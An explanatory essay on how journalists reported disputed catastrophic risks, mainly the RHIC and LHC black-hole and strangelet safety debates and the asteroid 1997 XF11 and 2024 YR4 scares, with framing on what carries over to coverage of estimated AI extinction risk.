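# How the press reported other disputed catastrophic risks, and what carries over to AI

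## The problem of reporting a small chance of catastrophe

A tail risk is an outcome that experts judge unlikely but that would do very great harm. The name comes from statistics, where rare, extreme results lie in the thin "tail" of a distribution. A large asteroid hitting the Earth is a standard example. Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, put the chance that an object more than a mile wide will strike during a human lifetime at one in several thousand, and thought that such a strike could threaten civilisation. Some tail risks are also existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an irreversible collapse.

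Reporters have covered several such claims since the late 1990s. Critics said that particle colliders might produce a black hole that would destroy the planet. Astronomers announced that particular asteroids might hit Earth on particular dates. Virologists altered bird flu in ways that might help it spread, and other scientists proposed cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, which could have global side effects. More recently, AI researchers have warned that the systems their field builds could kill everyone.

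### Why these stories are hard to report

Reporters can look up how many people died on the roads last year, but they have no past cases from which to estimate the chance that a laboratory experiment will destroy the Earth.

Even for asteroids, a comparatively well-understood hazard, the evidence is limited. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, generated five million imaginary asteroids from a model of the real population and followed them for 150 years. Three hit the Earth. That is about four chances in a billion per asteroid per year or, with an estimated 22,800 real objects at least 140 metres wide, roughly one impact every 11,000 years. One hit more or fewer in the simulation would have changed the frequency by about a third, but it would still fall within the range that other researchers have published since the 1950s.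 The frequency is therefore fairly well established, but the effects of a very large impact on the climate and plant life are much less certain, because there is little data on global effects.

There are no past catastrophes from colliders or AI from which to calculate a frequency, so estimates of the risk rest on argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when a scientist calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the figure assumes the scientist's reasoning is sound, and the chance of a flaw in that reasoning may be much bigger than one in a billion.

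Reporters also have to decide whom to ask, and one who ruled out everyone with a stake might have nobody left to interview. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, observed that the only people able to judge the safety of a leading-edge experiment are often the people involved in it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has said that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research. When its managers set up a group in 2007 to assess the safety of its new collider, all five members came from CERN's theory division. A stake can also give experts a reason to raise the alarm. Chapman noticed that several asteroid observers praised a mistaken warning in 1998 because the publicity might bring their programmes more money, though he believed that most of them were sincere about the danger. Some of the starkest warnings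 about AI come from employees of the companies that build it.

Another problem is that the size of a possible harm makes better copy than its probability. In Nieman Reports' *Journalists Can Be Seduced By Aspects of Risk*, a former television reporter who covered the environment for twenty years admitted that hints of danger and passionate quotes enliven any story, while the gap between public fear and expert opinion gets less room or none. Headlines can show the same emphasis. Scribner (2026) reported on researchers' extinction warnings for the news site Axios under the headline *Here's how AI could kill us all*, followed in brackets by the condition "if the worst fears come true".

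### Terms for good and bad coverage

Sensationalism is reporting that makes a risk look larger or better supported than the evidence allows. A small, clear example came in early 2025, when the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a chance of up to about 3 percent of hitting the Earth in 2032. An amateur scientist posted a fairly accurate map of the strip where it might hit. Borzych (2025), in a review for NASA titled *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reports that a newspaper then redrew the strip to cross several more countries, and some minor papers passed on the wrong map. Borzych also found that most of the coverage was factual.

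Dismissal is reporting that treats a risk as ruled out when the evidence has not ruled it out. It is harder to spot because it often means that no story appears. Johnson recounts that in 1999, when the press asked about black holes, physicists assured them that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energies needed to make one, and media interest faded. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, a collider then under construction at CERN could make them. This did not show that the collider was dangerous, but it removed the reason for dropping the subject.

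In *Risk journalism*, a guide for reporters, Climént complains that coverage too often sorts things into safe and unsafe. A reporter who uses only those two categories will overstate either the safety or the danger whenever the accurate answer is "probably safe".

False balance means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. In 2018, long after scientists had overwhelmingly agreed that climate change is real, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on whether it is, between a Green Party campaigner and a man who denied it. The campaigner refused to take part, and the programme went ahead with a substitute.

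Most reporters have neither the time nor the training to decide which scientist is right, the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody explained in Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*. As a substitute for judging, they quote each scientist accurately and include more than one view. Readers tend to conclude that nobody knows. Dunwoody's alternative is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter describes the competing positions and says how much evidence and expert support each has. Her example was a 2005 article in the journal *Science* about the ocean currents that carry warm water north through the Atlantic. The reporter, Richard Kerr, quoted scientists who still worried that global warming could shut the currents down, but made it clear that most specialists expected a slowdown at worst. The method requires a body of specialists whose opinion a reporter can find out. It helps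 less when nearly all of them work on the project in question, or when they are badly split.

Expert selection means choosing whom to quote and deciding on which questions each person is an authority. In March 1998 the astronomer Brian Marsden announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. Marsden ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, so he was the obvious person for reporters to call. But by Chapman's account, he was mainly skilled at predicting where objects would appear in the sky. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California had developed the methods for calculating close encounters.

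An embargo is an agreement that gives reporters material early if they publish nothing before a set time. A journal might send them a paper on a Friday but bar stories until the following Wednesday. Chapman describes a related rule, under which journals such as *Nature* bar scientists from taking their results to the press before the paper is out. In both cases, someone other than the reporter decides when the public hears.

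### Why a quiet outcome proves little

Suppose forecasters warn of 100 unrelated dangers and give each a 3 percent chance of happening. If that figure is right, about three of the dangers will happen and about 97 will not. Anyone who looked only at the outcomes would count about 97 mistakes, even though this is the result the forecasts implied.

If nothing happens after a single warning, that is almost no evidence against the warning. The chance of nothing happening was 97 percent if the 3 percent figure was right, and 100 percent if there was never any danger. A reader who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the 3 percent figure a probability of 0.97 / (0.97 + 1), or about 49 percent, which is a drop of less than one percentage point.

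A long series of forecasts is more useful. If each of the 100 dangers has a 3 percent chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 0.97 to the power of 100, or a little under 5 percent. If none did happen, there would be some reason to suspect that the forecasters had set their figures too high. But this works only if the warnings are independent, and a hundred warnings about AI that rely on the same few arguments would not be. There would also be nobody left to check the forecasts if a warning of extinction came true.

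Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a real example of a small chance of catastrophe. The chance that it would hit Earth, calculated from the observations so far, peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025. Within a week, further observations had reduced it to 0.004 percent. The figure for an earlier asteroid, Apophis, had peaked at 2.7 percent in 2004. With two independent chances of that size, neither impact would happen about 94 times in 100. NPR's *The odds of a 'city-killer' asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero* (2025) reported the change well, first reminding readers that astronomers had said all along that this was the most likely outcome. A separate chance of about 4 percent that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon remained until *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) ruled that out too.

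*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing on disaster warnings, defines a false alarm as any warning that no event follows, which includes the Earth warning. That definition suits a siren, which is either on or off. If it were applied to warnings of a 3 percent chance, 97 in every 100 sound warnings would count as false alarms. A fairer test is whether the evidence at the time supported the probability, which readers can judge only if the warning stated it. The briefing recommends including uncertainty information in every warning. The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, made a similar point about storm forecasts in May 2026, noting that people easily hear a 70 percent chance as near-certainty until the storm fails to arrive.

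None of this excuses a careless warning. The asteroid in the 1998 warning will miss too, but that warning was wrong from the start. Chapman reports that the observations already in hand were enough to put the chance of a hit in 2028 at practically zero, and that Marsden had not asked any outside scientist to check his work. The two asteroid stories have the same outcome and differ only in the evidence available when the warnings went out.

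### Why a small chance can still matter

People usually weigh an unlikely harm by multiplying its probability by its size. The result is the expected number of deaths, an average over many imagined repetitions. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths. That is why Ord and colleagues thought an extra risk of that kind worth examining, though the same extra chance of a house fire is not.

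*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) calculates the expected deaths from a collider at Brookhaven in the United States by multiplying the chance that it would destroy the Earth by the world's population, then six billion. One group of physicists had put that chance at less than 2 in 100 million and described that limit as safe. The limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from another group, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent thought it clear that the collider would never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The leader of a CERN safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

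Kent's argument is the stronger one in that exchange, but he added a caution that a hurried reporter could easily leave out. The physicists had calculated upper limits, which are consistent with a true risk of zero, so the headline "Collider expected to kill 120" would have been false.

Chapman multiplies the chance of an asteroid impact by the deaths it would cause and gets an average of hundreds of deaths a year worldwide. That is comparable to the toll from some ordinary natural hazards, but in nearly every year asteroids kill no one. Nugent and colleagues warn that such averages can hide rare global disasters behind far more common local ones.

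In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that, with a world population of more than eight billion, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves over eight million expected lives. He adds that he does not really know how worried he ought to be, and the calculation cannot settle that. The arithmetic can also be abused, since anyone can inflate the result by claiming a big enough disaster, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay in favour of taking small chances of great harm seriously, replies that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". The multiplication gives a reporter good reason to look into a claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is true.

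### The questions and the cases

Whether the catastrophe happened shows little about the quality of the coverage, so a fair judgment has to rest on the information available on the day of publication. The same questions apply to every case.

- What did anyone know on the day, and how firmly?
- What did newspapers and broadcasters print, and did the probability appear alongside the harm?
- Whom did reporters quote, and was each person an authority on that particular question?
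- Who controlled the timing: the scientists, a journal, a government agency, a company or the reporter?
- Could later evidence settle the matter, and how soon?

Seven disputes are useful to compare because in each of them specialists argued in public over a remote or uncertain danger, and the press had to cover it without knowing the answer. They differ mainly in the kind of evidence involved. New observations can rule out an asteroid impact within days or weeks, and astronomers changed how they check and announce such results in the 27 years between the two asteroid stories. The collider dispute depended largely on theory. In the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012, the details of the experiments were themselves a possible danger, so part of the argument was whether to publish them. The laboratory-leak dispute is about the cause of a pandemic that has already happened. In the solar geoengineering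 dispute, both acting and letting the planet warm carry dangers.

AI is a harder case than the other risks because researchers do not agree that the probability of catastrophe is low, so a reporter who calls the danger "unlikely" is taking a side. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. Even the median is above the peak for 2024 YR4, although the asteroid figure came from measured positions and the survey figure from personal judgment. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that all humans would die at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting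 the extinction math*, objected that no data support such numbers, but restated the deadline as 2030. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their view, and *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* disputes that near-certainty. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects all such estimates, arguing that extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for anyone to justify a figure.

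## Particle colliders and black holes, 1999 to 2008

A particle collider speeds up two beams of particles in opposite directions and smashes them into each other so that physicists can study the debris. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides the nuclei of gold atoms. Walter Wagner, a reader of *Scientific American*, wrote to ask whether it could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The magazine printed his letter in July 1999 with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize.

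According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), Wilczek replied that a black hole was not credible. He then added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of strange matter, which contains many particles called strange quarks and, some theorists thought, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. In the worst case, a strangelet would turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter, and the process would continue until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible".

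He had called the strangelets possible but the disaster implausible, and the press soon dropped that distinction. According to Scientific American's *Worries about LHC black hole resurface*, written ten years later, the media "seized on the mention". On 18 July *The Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

### What the Brookhaven physicists argued

Before the end of July, the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report. They had little difficulty with the question of black holes. In the revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues estimated that the effects of gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) times weaker than those of the nuclear force.

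Strangelets are very small lumps of strange matter. For them to cause a catastrophe, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and strangelets would have to last at least a short time. A collision would also have to be able to make a strangelet, and the strangelet would have to be negatively charged. A positive one would repel nuclei, which are also positive, and so would do no harm on Earth. The four physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely, and they knew of no plausible reason why strangelets should be negative or why RHIC should make them.

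They also made the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include some heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it and plenty of iron on its surface, so iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce only about 200 billion collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

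Three theorists at CERN applied the same reasoning to stars. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in open space, and any strangelets they made would end up in newly forming stars and blow them apart. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years. The theorists used this rate to derive their limit of 1 in 50 million, which allows up to 120 expected deaths.

### How much the Moon could prove

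The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent then chose to play devil's advocate against both arguments. RHIC collides gold with gold, but cosmic rays contain very little gold, so the Moon's survival can only put an upper limit on the risk if a more common kind of collision is a fair substitute. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) showed how much that limit depends on the choice of substitute.

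| Collisions on the Moon that count as equivalent to RHIC's | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold and similar nuclei on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Only gold and similar nuclei on each other | No useful limit |

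The strictest limit is 500,000 times lower than the loosest, and the last row gives no limit. The argument from stars also had a gap, because a strangelet that lasted longer than about a millionth of a second but less than a million years could destroy the Earth, but such a strangelet made in space would decay before it reached a star.

Kent also found mistakes in how the physicists had described their numbers. The CERN theorists had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is equivalent to 50 million ten-year runs. If each run carried a 1-in-50-million chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven physicists said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

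Kent later guessed at how they had come to write this. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, then on the most cautious assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would almost certainly have been destroyed. That makes its survival look enormously reassuring. But if the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a large risk but is very little evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

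After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven physicists removed the phrase about a comfortable margin and wrote that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. But they did not concede that the machine was dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues replied that anyone who allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions" can make any limit disappear, and they considered the theoretical case sufficient without the evidence from the Moon. Kent, who had not attacked the theoretical case, complained that the public had heard a different one. Widely publicised reassurances had relied on the original figures, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to bring the revised report to the press's attention. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version. The press had lost interest when the first reports came out and did not cover the corrections.

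Besides his comparison with expected deaths, Kent used British guidelines for nuclear waste to work out what level of risk would be safe enough. Operators were supposed to keep reducing the risk of a serious accident, one that would typically kill fewer than ten people, until it was below one in a million a year. If that is the limit for killing about five people, the limit for killing six billion should be roughly a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations lowered the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

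Such limits might be impossible to meet, as Kent acknowledged, and they leave out the benefits of research. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent was unpersuaded, since nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year because people die of other causes anyway. His figures depend on moral choices that others may reject, but it is hard to dispute his main recommendation, which was to agree on a limit before the experiment and have people with no stake in it check whether the machine meets the limit. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) found that regulators in the United States often step in when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one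 person. Government laboratories there, by contrast, decide for themselves what risks their experiments may carry.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, writing in *Nature*, identified another gap in the safety case, which affects any argument that infers safety from our own survival. One fear about RHIC was that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The Brookhaven physicists had answered that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves in a place that has survived, however rare such places are. They repaired the argument using the age of the Earth. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth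 formed rather late. The repaired argument still put the risk from colliders very low, but no one had published it when RHIC started up in 2000.

### Why the Large Hadron Collider needed a new argument

The assurance that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole was based on the assumption that space has three dimensions. In 2001, theorists overturned it using theories in which space has more dimensions and gravity is far stronger than usual at very short distances. One of them, Steven Giddings, suggested that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building under the French-Swiss border, might make a black hole every second.

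In 2003 a CERN panel accepted that the collider might make black holes but said they would evaporate at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass, and that the smallest lose it fastest. Nearly all physicists accepted that this radiation exists, but nobody had observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, a leading authority on the effect, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Wagner used their paper to argue that the collider's black holes might not evaporate.

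Dennis Overbye of *The New York Times* then asked Unruh, who had raised the doubt in the first place. Unruh said that the critics had missed his point and that, for black holes not to evaporate, physics "would really, really have to be weird". Readers learned from his answer how much weight the doubt deserved.

Another reason to expect evaporation does not depend on the details of Hawking's calculation. In quantum physics, an object decays unless some conservation law forbids it. A black hole made from ordinary particles has no property that would stop it from turning back into them, and it should do so in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) sets out this argument and then assumes, to be safe, that it is wrong.

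### White dwarfs and neutron stars

Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more than seven times the LHC's collision energy. If the LHC makes black holes that last, cosmic rays should have been making the same black holes for billions of years, and the Earth has survived.

The Earth's survival is not evidence that the collider is safe if black holes made by cosmic rays pass straight through the planet and some made by the collider stay. This could happen because they would move at different speeds. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it makes flies onward at nearly the speed of light. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels. Most of the black holes would still leave the planet, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

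This gap is easy to close for black holes with an electric charge, because the matter they passed through would slow them, and the Earth or the Sun would stop them. Matter would barely slow a neutral one. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but does not evaporate, since both processes depend on similar quantum effects. They also considered that case.

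They first calculated how fast a trapped black hole could grow. It would be far smaller than an atom, and at the start it could absorb only what came very close. Its growth would depend on the distance at which the extra-strong gravity gives way to ordinary gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), the black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do noticeable damage. At greater distances it might take much less time, with a lower limit of only tens of thousands of years in one version with two extra dimensions.

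For those cases, Giddings and Mangano needed an object dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. They used white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, which have roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. In the scenarios where the Earth is in danger soonest, cosmic rays would have made black holes on a white dwarf, and the trapped black holes would have consumed the star within a few thousand years. But one of the white dwarfs they used, WD2159-754, is about 2.5 billion years old.

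Some white dwarfs are unsuitable for this argument because they are too light to stop the black holes or have magnetic fields that drain energy from incoming cosmic rays. By Johnson's count, eight known stars had the right mass, field and age. They rule out every scenario in which ordinary gravity takes over only beyond about 1.5 nanometres. The Earth is safe anyway if ordinary gravity takes over at any distance up to 20 nanometres, so the two parts of the argument overlap. Giddings and Mangano also made safety harder to show by assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

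Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided a second check. Their magnetic fields are so strong that few cosmic rays reach them with enough energy. But many neutron stars have a companion star, where cosmic rays could make neutral black holes that would then fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. This evidence is a little weaker because it assumes that the most energetic cosmic rays are not almost all heavy nuclei, which was not yet certain.

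Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". A catastrophe would require space to have extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes to lose their charge without evaporating, and astronomers to be wrong about the white dwarfs. This argument is much better than the one from the Moon because it covers what happens when each assumption fails.

### Objections, replies and inflated summaries

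The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga published a critique in August 2008 claiming that a small risk of disaster remained and proposing that CERN raise the collider's energy gradually. He described an alternative model, by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a black hole might destroy the Earth but not white dwarfs. He also suggested that very small black holes might pass through a white dwarf without stopping.

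Giddings and Mangano answered within 19 days that Plaga had used a formula inconsistently, which he denied. Casadio and Harms, whose model Plaga had borrowed, later joined a colleague in arguing that the model led to no catastrophe. That is strong evidence against Plaga's first objection. As of late 2009, Johnson could find no reply from CERN to Plaga's objection about very small black holes. A reporter would have had good reason to ask about this, though the lack of a reply does not show that Plaga was right.

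Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, made a more alarming claim, which received less consideration. He calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. Two journals rejected his work, and a gravity specialist whom CERN had asked to comment found his reasoning invalid and self-contradictory.

Johnson's most useful observation for reporters is that the conclusion became stronger as it moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found no *significant* risk. The laboratory's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". The group argued from the fact that the planet still exists, although the paper had explained why this was not enough. A senior committee then called the group's work "proof" and wrote that it excluded any possibility of danger. The physics had not changed between the three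 documents. A journalist who read only the last one would have got the right answer, but with too much certainty and for a faulty reason.

### The lawsuit and the switch-on

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. CERN is immune from legal process in Switzerland and France, and the suit named the United States Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the machine. The court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, so no judge ruled on whether the collider was safe. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who sat on the safety group, called the critics "nuts" and hinted that Wagner was after money. The public court record showed that Wagner had asked for an injunction, not damages.

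CERN announced that it would send the first beam around the LHC on 10 September 2008. Roger Highfield, science editor of *The Telegraph* at the time, later recalled that one of the front-page headlines was "Will the world end on Wednesday?" (*The day the world switched on to particle physics*, CERN Courier, 2018).

The Large Hadron Collider could not have destroyed the Earth on the day it was switched on, even if the critics were right. CERN had planned no collisions for that day, and the beam had less energy than the one already running at a rival collider near Chicago. Rössler, one of the critics, had allowed five years for the disaster to happen. For the same reasons, the lack of a disaster that Wednesday was not evidence that the collider was safe. Yet in August Ellis had told colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to get the machine working, and that "within a few weeks time"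 they would know the safety group was right.

The day after the switch-on, Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the press had "almost universally discredited" the idea of a planet-eating black hole, apart from a few "scientifically ignorant" articles in papers such as *The Guardian* and *The Sun*. Yet fear of one had driven much of the coverage, perhaps most of it. By the definitions used here, this was an unusual kind of sensationalism, because most stories told readers that the danger was not real.

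The reviewer, Curtis Brainard, thought the fears deserved some serious attention. He pointed to an article by Overbye that April, which reported that a small number of level-headed scientists and environmentalists found physicists and their government sponsors too cavalier about such risks. The physicist Francesco Calogero, who had accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of an organisation of scientists against nuclear weapons, had made a similar criticism in 2000. He wrote that most of the colleagues with whom he had discussed RHIC seemed more worried about public relations than about complete objectivity. Calogero regarded black holes at RHIC as definitely excluded and objected only to the lack of candour, so a story could report his objection without suggesting that the world was about to end.

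Reporters were right to reject the doomsday claim, but they could do so without having read any of the physics. Brainard's review gives no reason why the scenario fails, beyond noting that most physicists saw no cause for panic. Gillies (2024), CERN's former head of communications, recalls in *Angels & Demons, Tom Hanks and Peter Higgs* that its press office spent much of its time explaining that the LHC was a "minnow" beside the energies found in nature. This is true, but this version of the argument needs the extra step. One more sentence would have supplied it: "Even if such black holes formed and lasted, they would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see."

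The BBC's choice of presenter shows how close the coverage could be to the project. Radio 4 devoted a whole day to the switch-on, broadcasting from a studio beside the control room. Its anchor, Brian Cox, was a physicist on one of the LHC's experiments. He could explain the machine better than most journalists, but he had also said that anyone who thought it would destroy the world was "a twat", which made him a poor choice to put the critics' questions to CERN.

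### How CERN handled the press

CERN had been preparing for this attention for years. In 2005 the BBC broadcast *End Day*, a drama that showed several ways humanity could die, one of them involving a particle accelerator. In Dan Brown's novel *Angels & Demons*, thieves steal antimatter from CERN to blow up the Vatican. The laboratory answered the novel with a playful web page that separated fact from fiction, and traffic to its site rose tenfold. It also invited journalists to see the collider before the tunnel closed, and media visits rose from about 200 a year to 600 in 2007.

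Engineers would normally start up a new accelerator in private, since so much can go wrong. But reporters told CERN that they were coming whether it invited them or not. Gillies told the director-general that CERN could either let them in or leave them outside the fence to report that it was starting "the doomsday machine in secrecy". CERN let them in. Shortly afterwards, in *A word from James Gillies*, he counted 300 journalists on site and more than 2,000 television broadcasts. The often-repeated audience figure of a billion was an estimate by the broadcasting service that distributed the pictures of how many people might have been exposed to them.

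CERN's openness about the machine worked well, but it handled the black hole story less well. In Chalmers's interview *CERN* (2009), Gillies said the story had helped by generating interest but had also frightened a great many people, some of whom phoned to ask who CERN was accountable to. CERN had not wanted to engage with "the scaremongers", and physicists elsewhere had been slow to speak up. "We needed other voices," he said. In August, Ellis had told his colleagues about an opinion poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. Even with good physics behind it, reassurance from the laboratory about to switch on the machine was unlikely to be enough for them.

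An electrical fault damaged the collider nine days after the switch-on and stopped it for 14 months. During the delay, Casadio and his colleagues released their paper arguing that the LHC could not cause a catastrophe. They mentioned that, in one five-dimensional theory, tiny black holes might last for seconds before decaying, but calculated that even these could not grow to a dangerous size. Fox News covered the paper under the headline "Scientists Not So Sure 'Doomsday Machine' Won't Destroy World".

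## Asteroid 1997 XF11 and the review rules that followed

An asteroid's path is much easier to check than the safety of a collider. Astronomers measure its position on several nights, fit an orbit to the measurements and calculate where it will be years later. Anyone with the same measurements and the right software can repeat the work within hours. Even so, in March 1998 newspapers around the world reported that asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit Earth, although the existing measurements ruled that out.

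Jim Scotti of the Spacewatch programme in Arizona discovered 1997 XF11 in December 1997. It was about a mile wide, and its orbit came very close to the Earth's, so Brian Marsden of the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, added it to his list of potentially hazardous asteroids as the 108th entry. Few asteroids on such a list ever come close to hitting the Earth, since both would have to reach the same point at the same time.

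After 60 days of observations, Marsden expected the asteroid to miss the Earth by 500,000 miles in October 2028. Then Peter Shelus observed it from Texas on 3 and 4 March. His measurements reduced the predicted distance to 30,000 miles from the Earth's centre, according to Marsden's press sheet, archived by Internet Scout. Marsden usually held new measurements for a month before posting them, and he had not yet posted these.

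### Wednesday, 11 March

Early in the afternoon, Marsden announced the close approach in a circular of the International Astronomical Union (IAU). These circulars alert observers to anything in the sky that needs quick follow-up. Marsden gave the new distance with an exclamation mark and wrote that the asteroid was "virtually certain" to pass well inside the Moon's orbit. The circular did not mention a collision. But Marsden knew that science reporters subscribed to the circulars, so he had also written a press sheet, which described the chance of a collision as small but "not entirely out of the question".

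Within half an hour, the American Astronomical Society's press officer had obtained the sheet and emailed it unchecked to his list of journalists. *The New York Times* and *The Dallas Morning News* had already started writing from the circular alone.

Marsden had given no figure for the chance of a collision. Within two hours Alan Harris, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), sent nine colleagues an estimate of at least 1 in 1,000. He had compared the area of the Earth's disc with that of a circle as wide as Marsden's stated uncertainty. This was a reasonable reading of the announcement, but the real region of uncertainty was not a circle.

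Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas, also at JPL, were more suspicious. In 1992 Marsden had told reporters that a comet, Swift-Tuttle, had a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting the Earth in the 22nd century, and Yeomans had shown that it would miss. This time they asked Marsden for the Texas measurements. While they waited about two hours for them, they calculated a probability of practically zero from the measurements he had posted up to early February. Fifteen minutes after the Texas measurements arrived, Chodas had the same answer. Yeomans emailed "that's zero folks" to colleagues that evening, five hours after the circular.

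Three months of observations had determined the asteroid's path well but its timing badly, so its possible positions in 2028 formed a strip more than 1,000 times as long as it was wide. The observations could not show how close the asteroid would come to the Earth, but they ruled out a collision because the strip missed the planet. The middle of the strip happened to lie near the Earth, which had startled Marsden, but Chapman calls this accidental and insignificant.

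That evening two colleagues asked Marsden to send out JPL's result in a new circular. He refused because the collision had been mentioned only in the press sheet, and he did not think a circular should correct a press sheet. By then the story was on the television news.

### Thursday, 12 March

*The New York Times* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Asteroid Is Expected to Make A Pass Close to Earth in 2028". NDTV's *An Asteroid Was Streaking Towards Earth. A Collision Seemed All Too Possible* (2017) reports that *The Washington Post* ran it on an inside page. The *Times* headline accurately reflected Marsden's announcement. But The Austin Chronicle's column *Asteroid Conundrum* (1998) quotes the article as also describing tidal waves, "continent-sized fires" and dust that could cool the planet. Marsden had told the paper that an impact would not necessarily wipe out the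 human race, which the columnist found "small comfort". Marsden had not given a probability of impact, so readers had a detailed description of the harm without his estimate of how likely it was.

Andrea Milani, in Pisa, found the circular in his email and tried to check it while reporters phoned him. The measurements on Marsden's website stopped at 4 February. Some of the orbits Milani fitted to them passed far beyond the Moon and others close to the Earth, and he could not fully test Marsden's result. This account comes from *The 1997 XF11 Affair* (Chapman, 1998), an early draft of a case study that includes a log of the two days.

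Chapman was telling reporters to call Yeomans. They did, then went back to Marsden, who still said the asteroid might hit. Around midday Chapman phoned Marsden and begged him to compare notes with Yeomans, but Marsden refused. Marsden's office gave *The Washington Post* a more forgiving account. It said he was doing television interviews all day and heard of JPL's conclusion late, from reporters (Sawyer, *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*). That account is hard to reconcile with the request he had turned down the night before.

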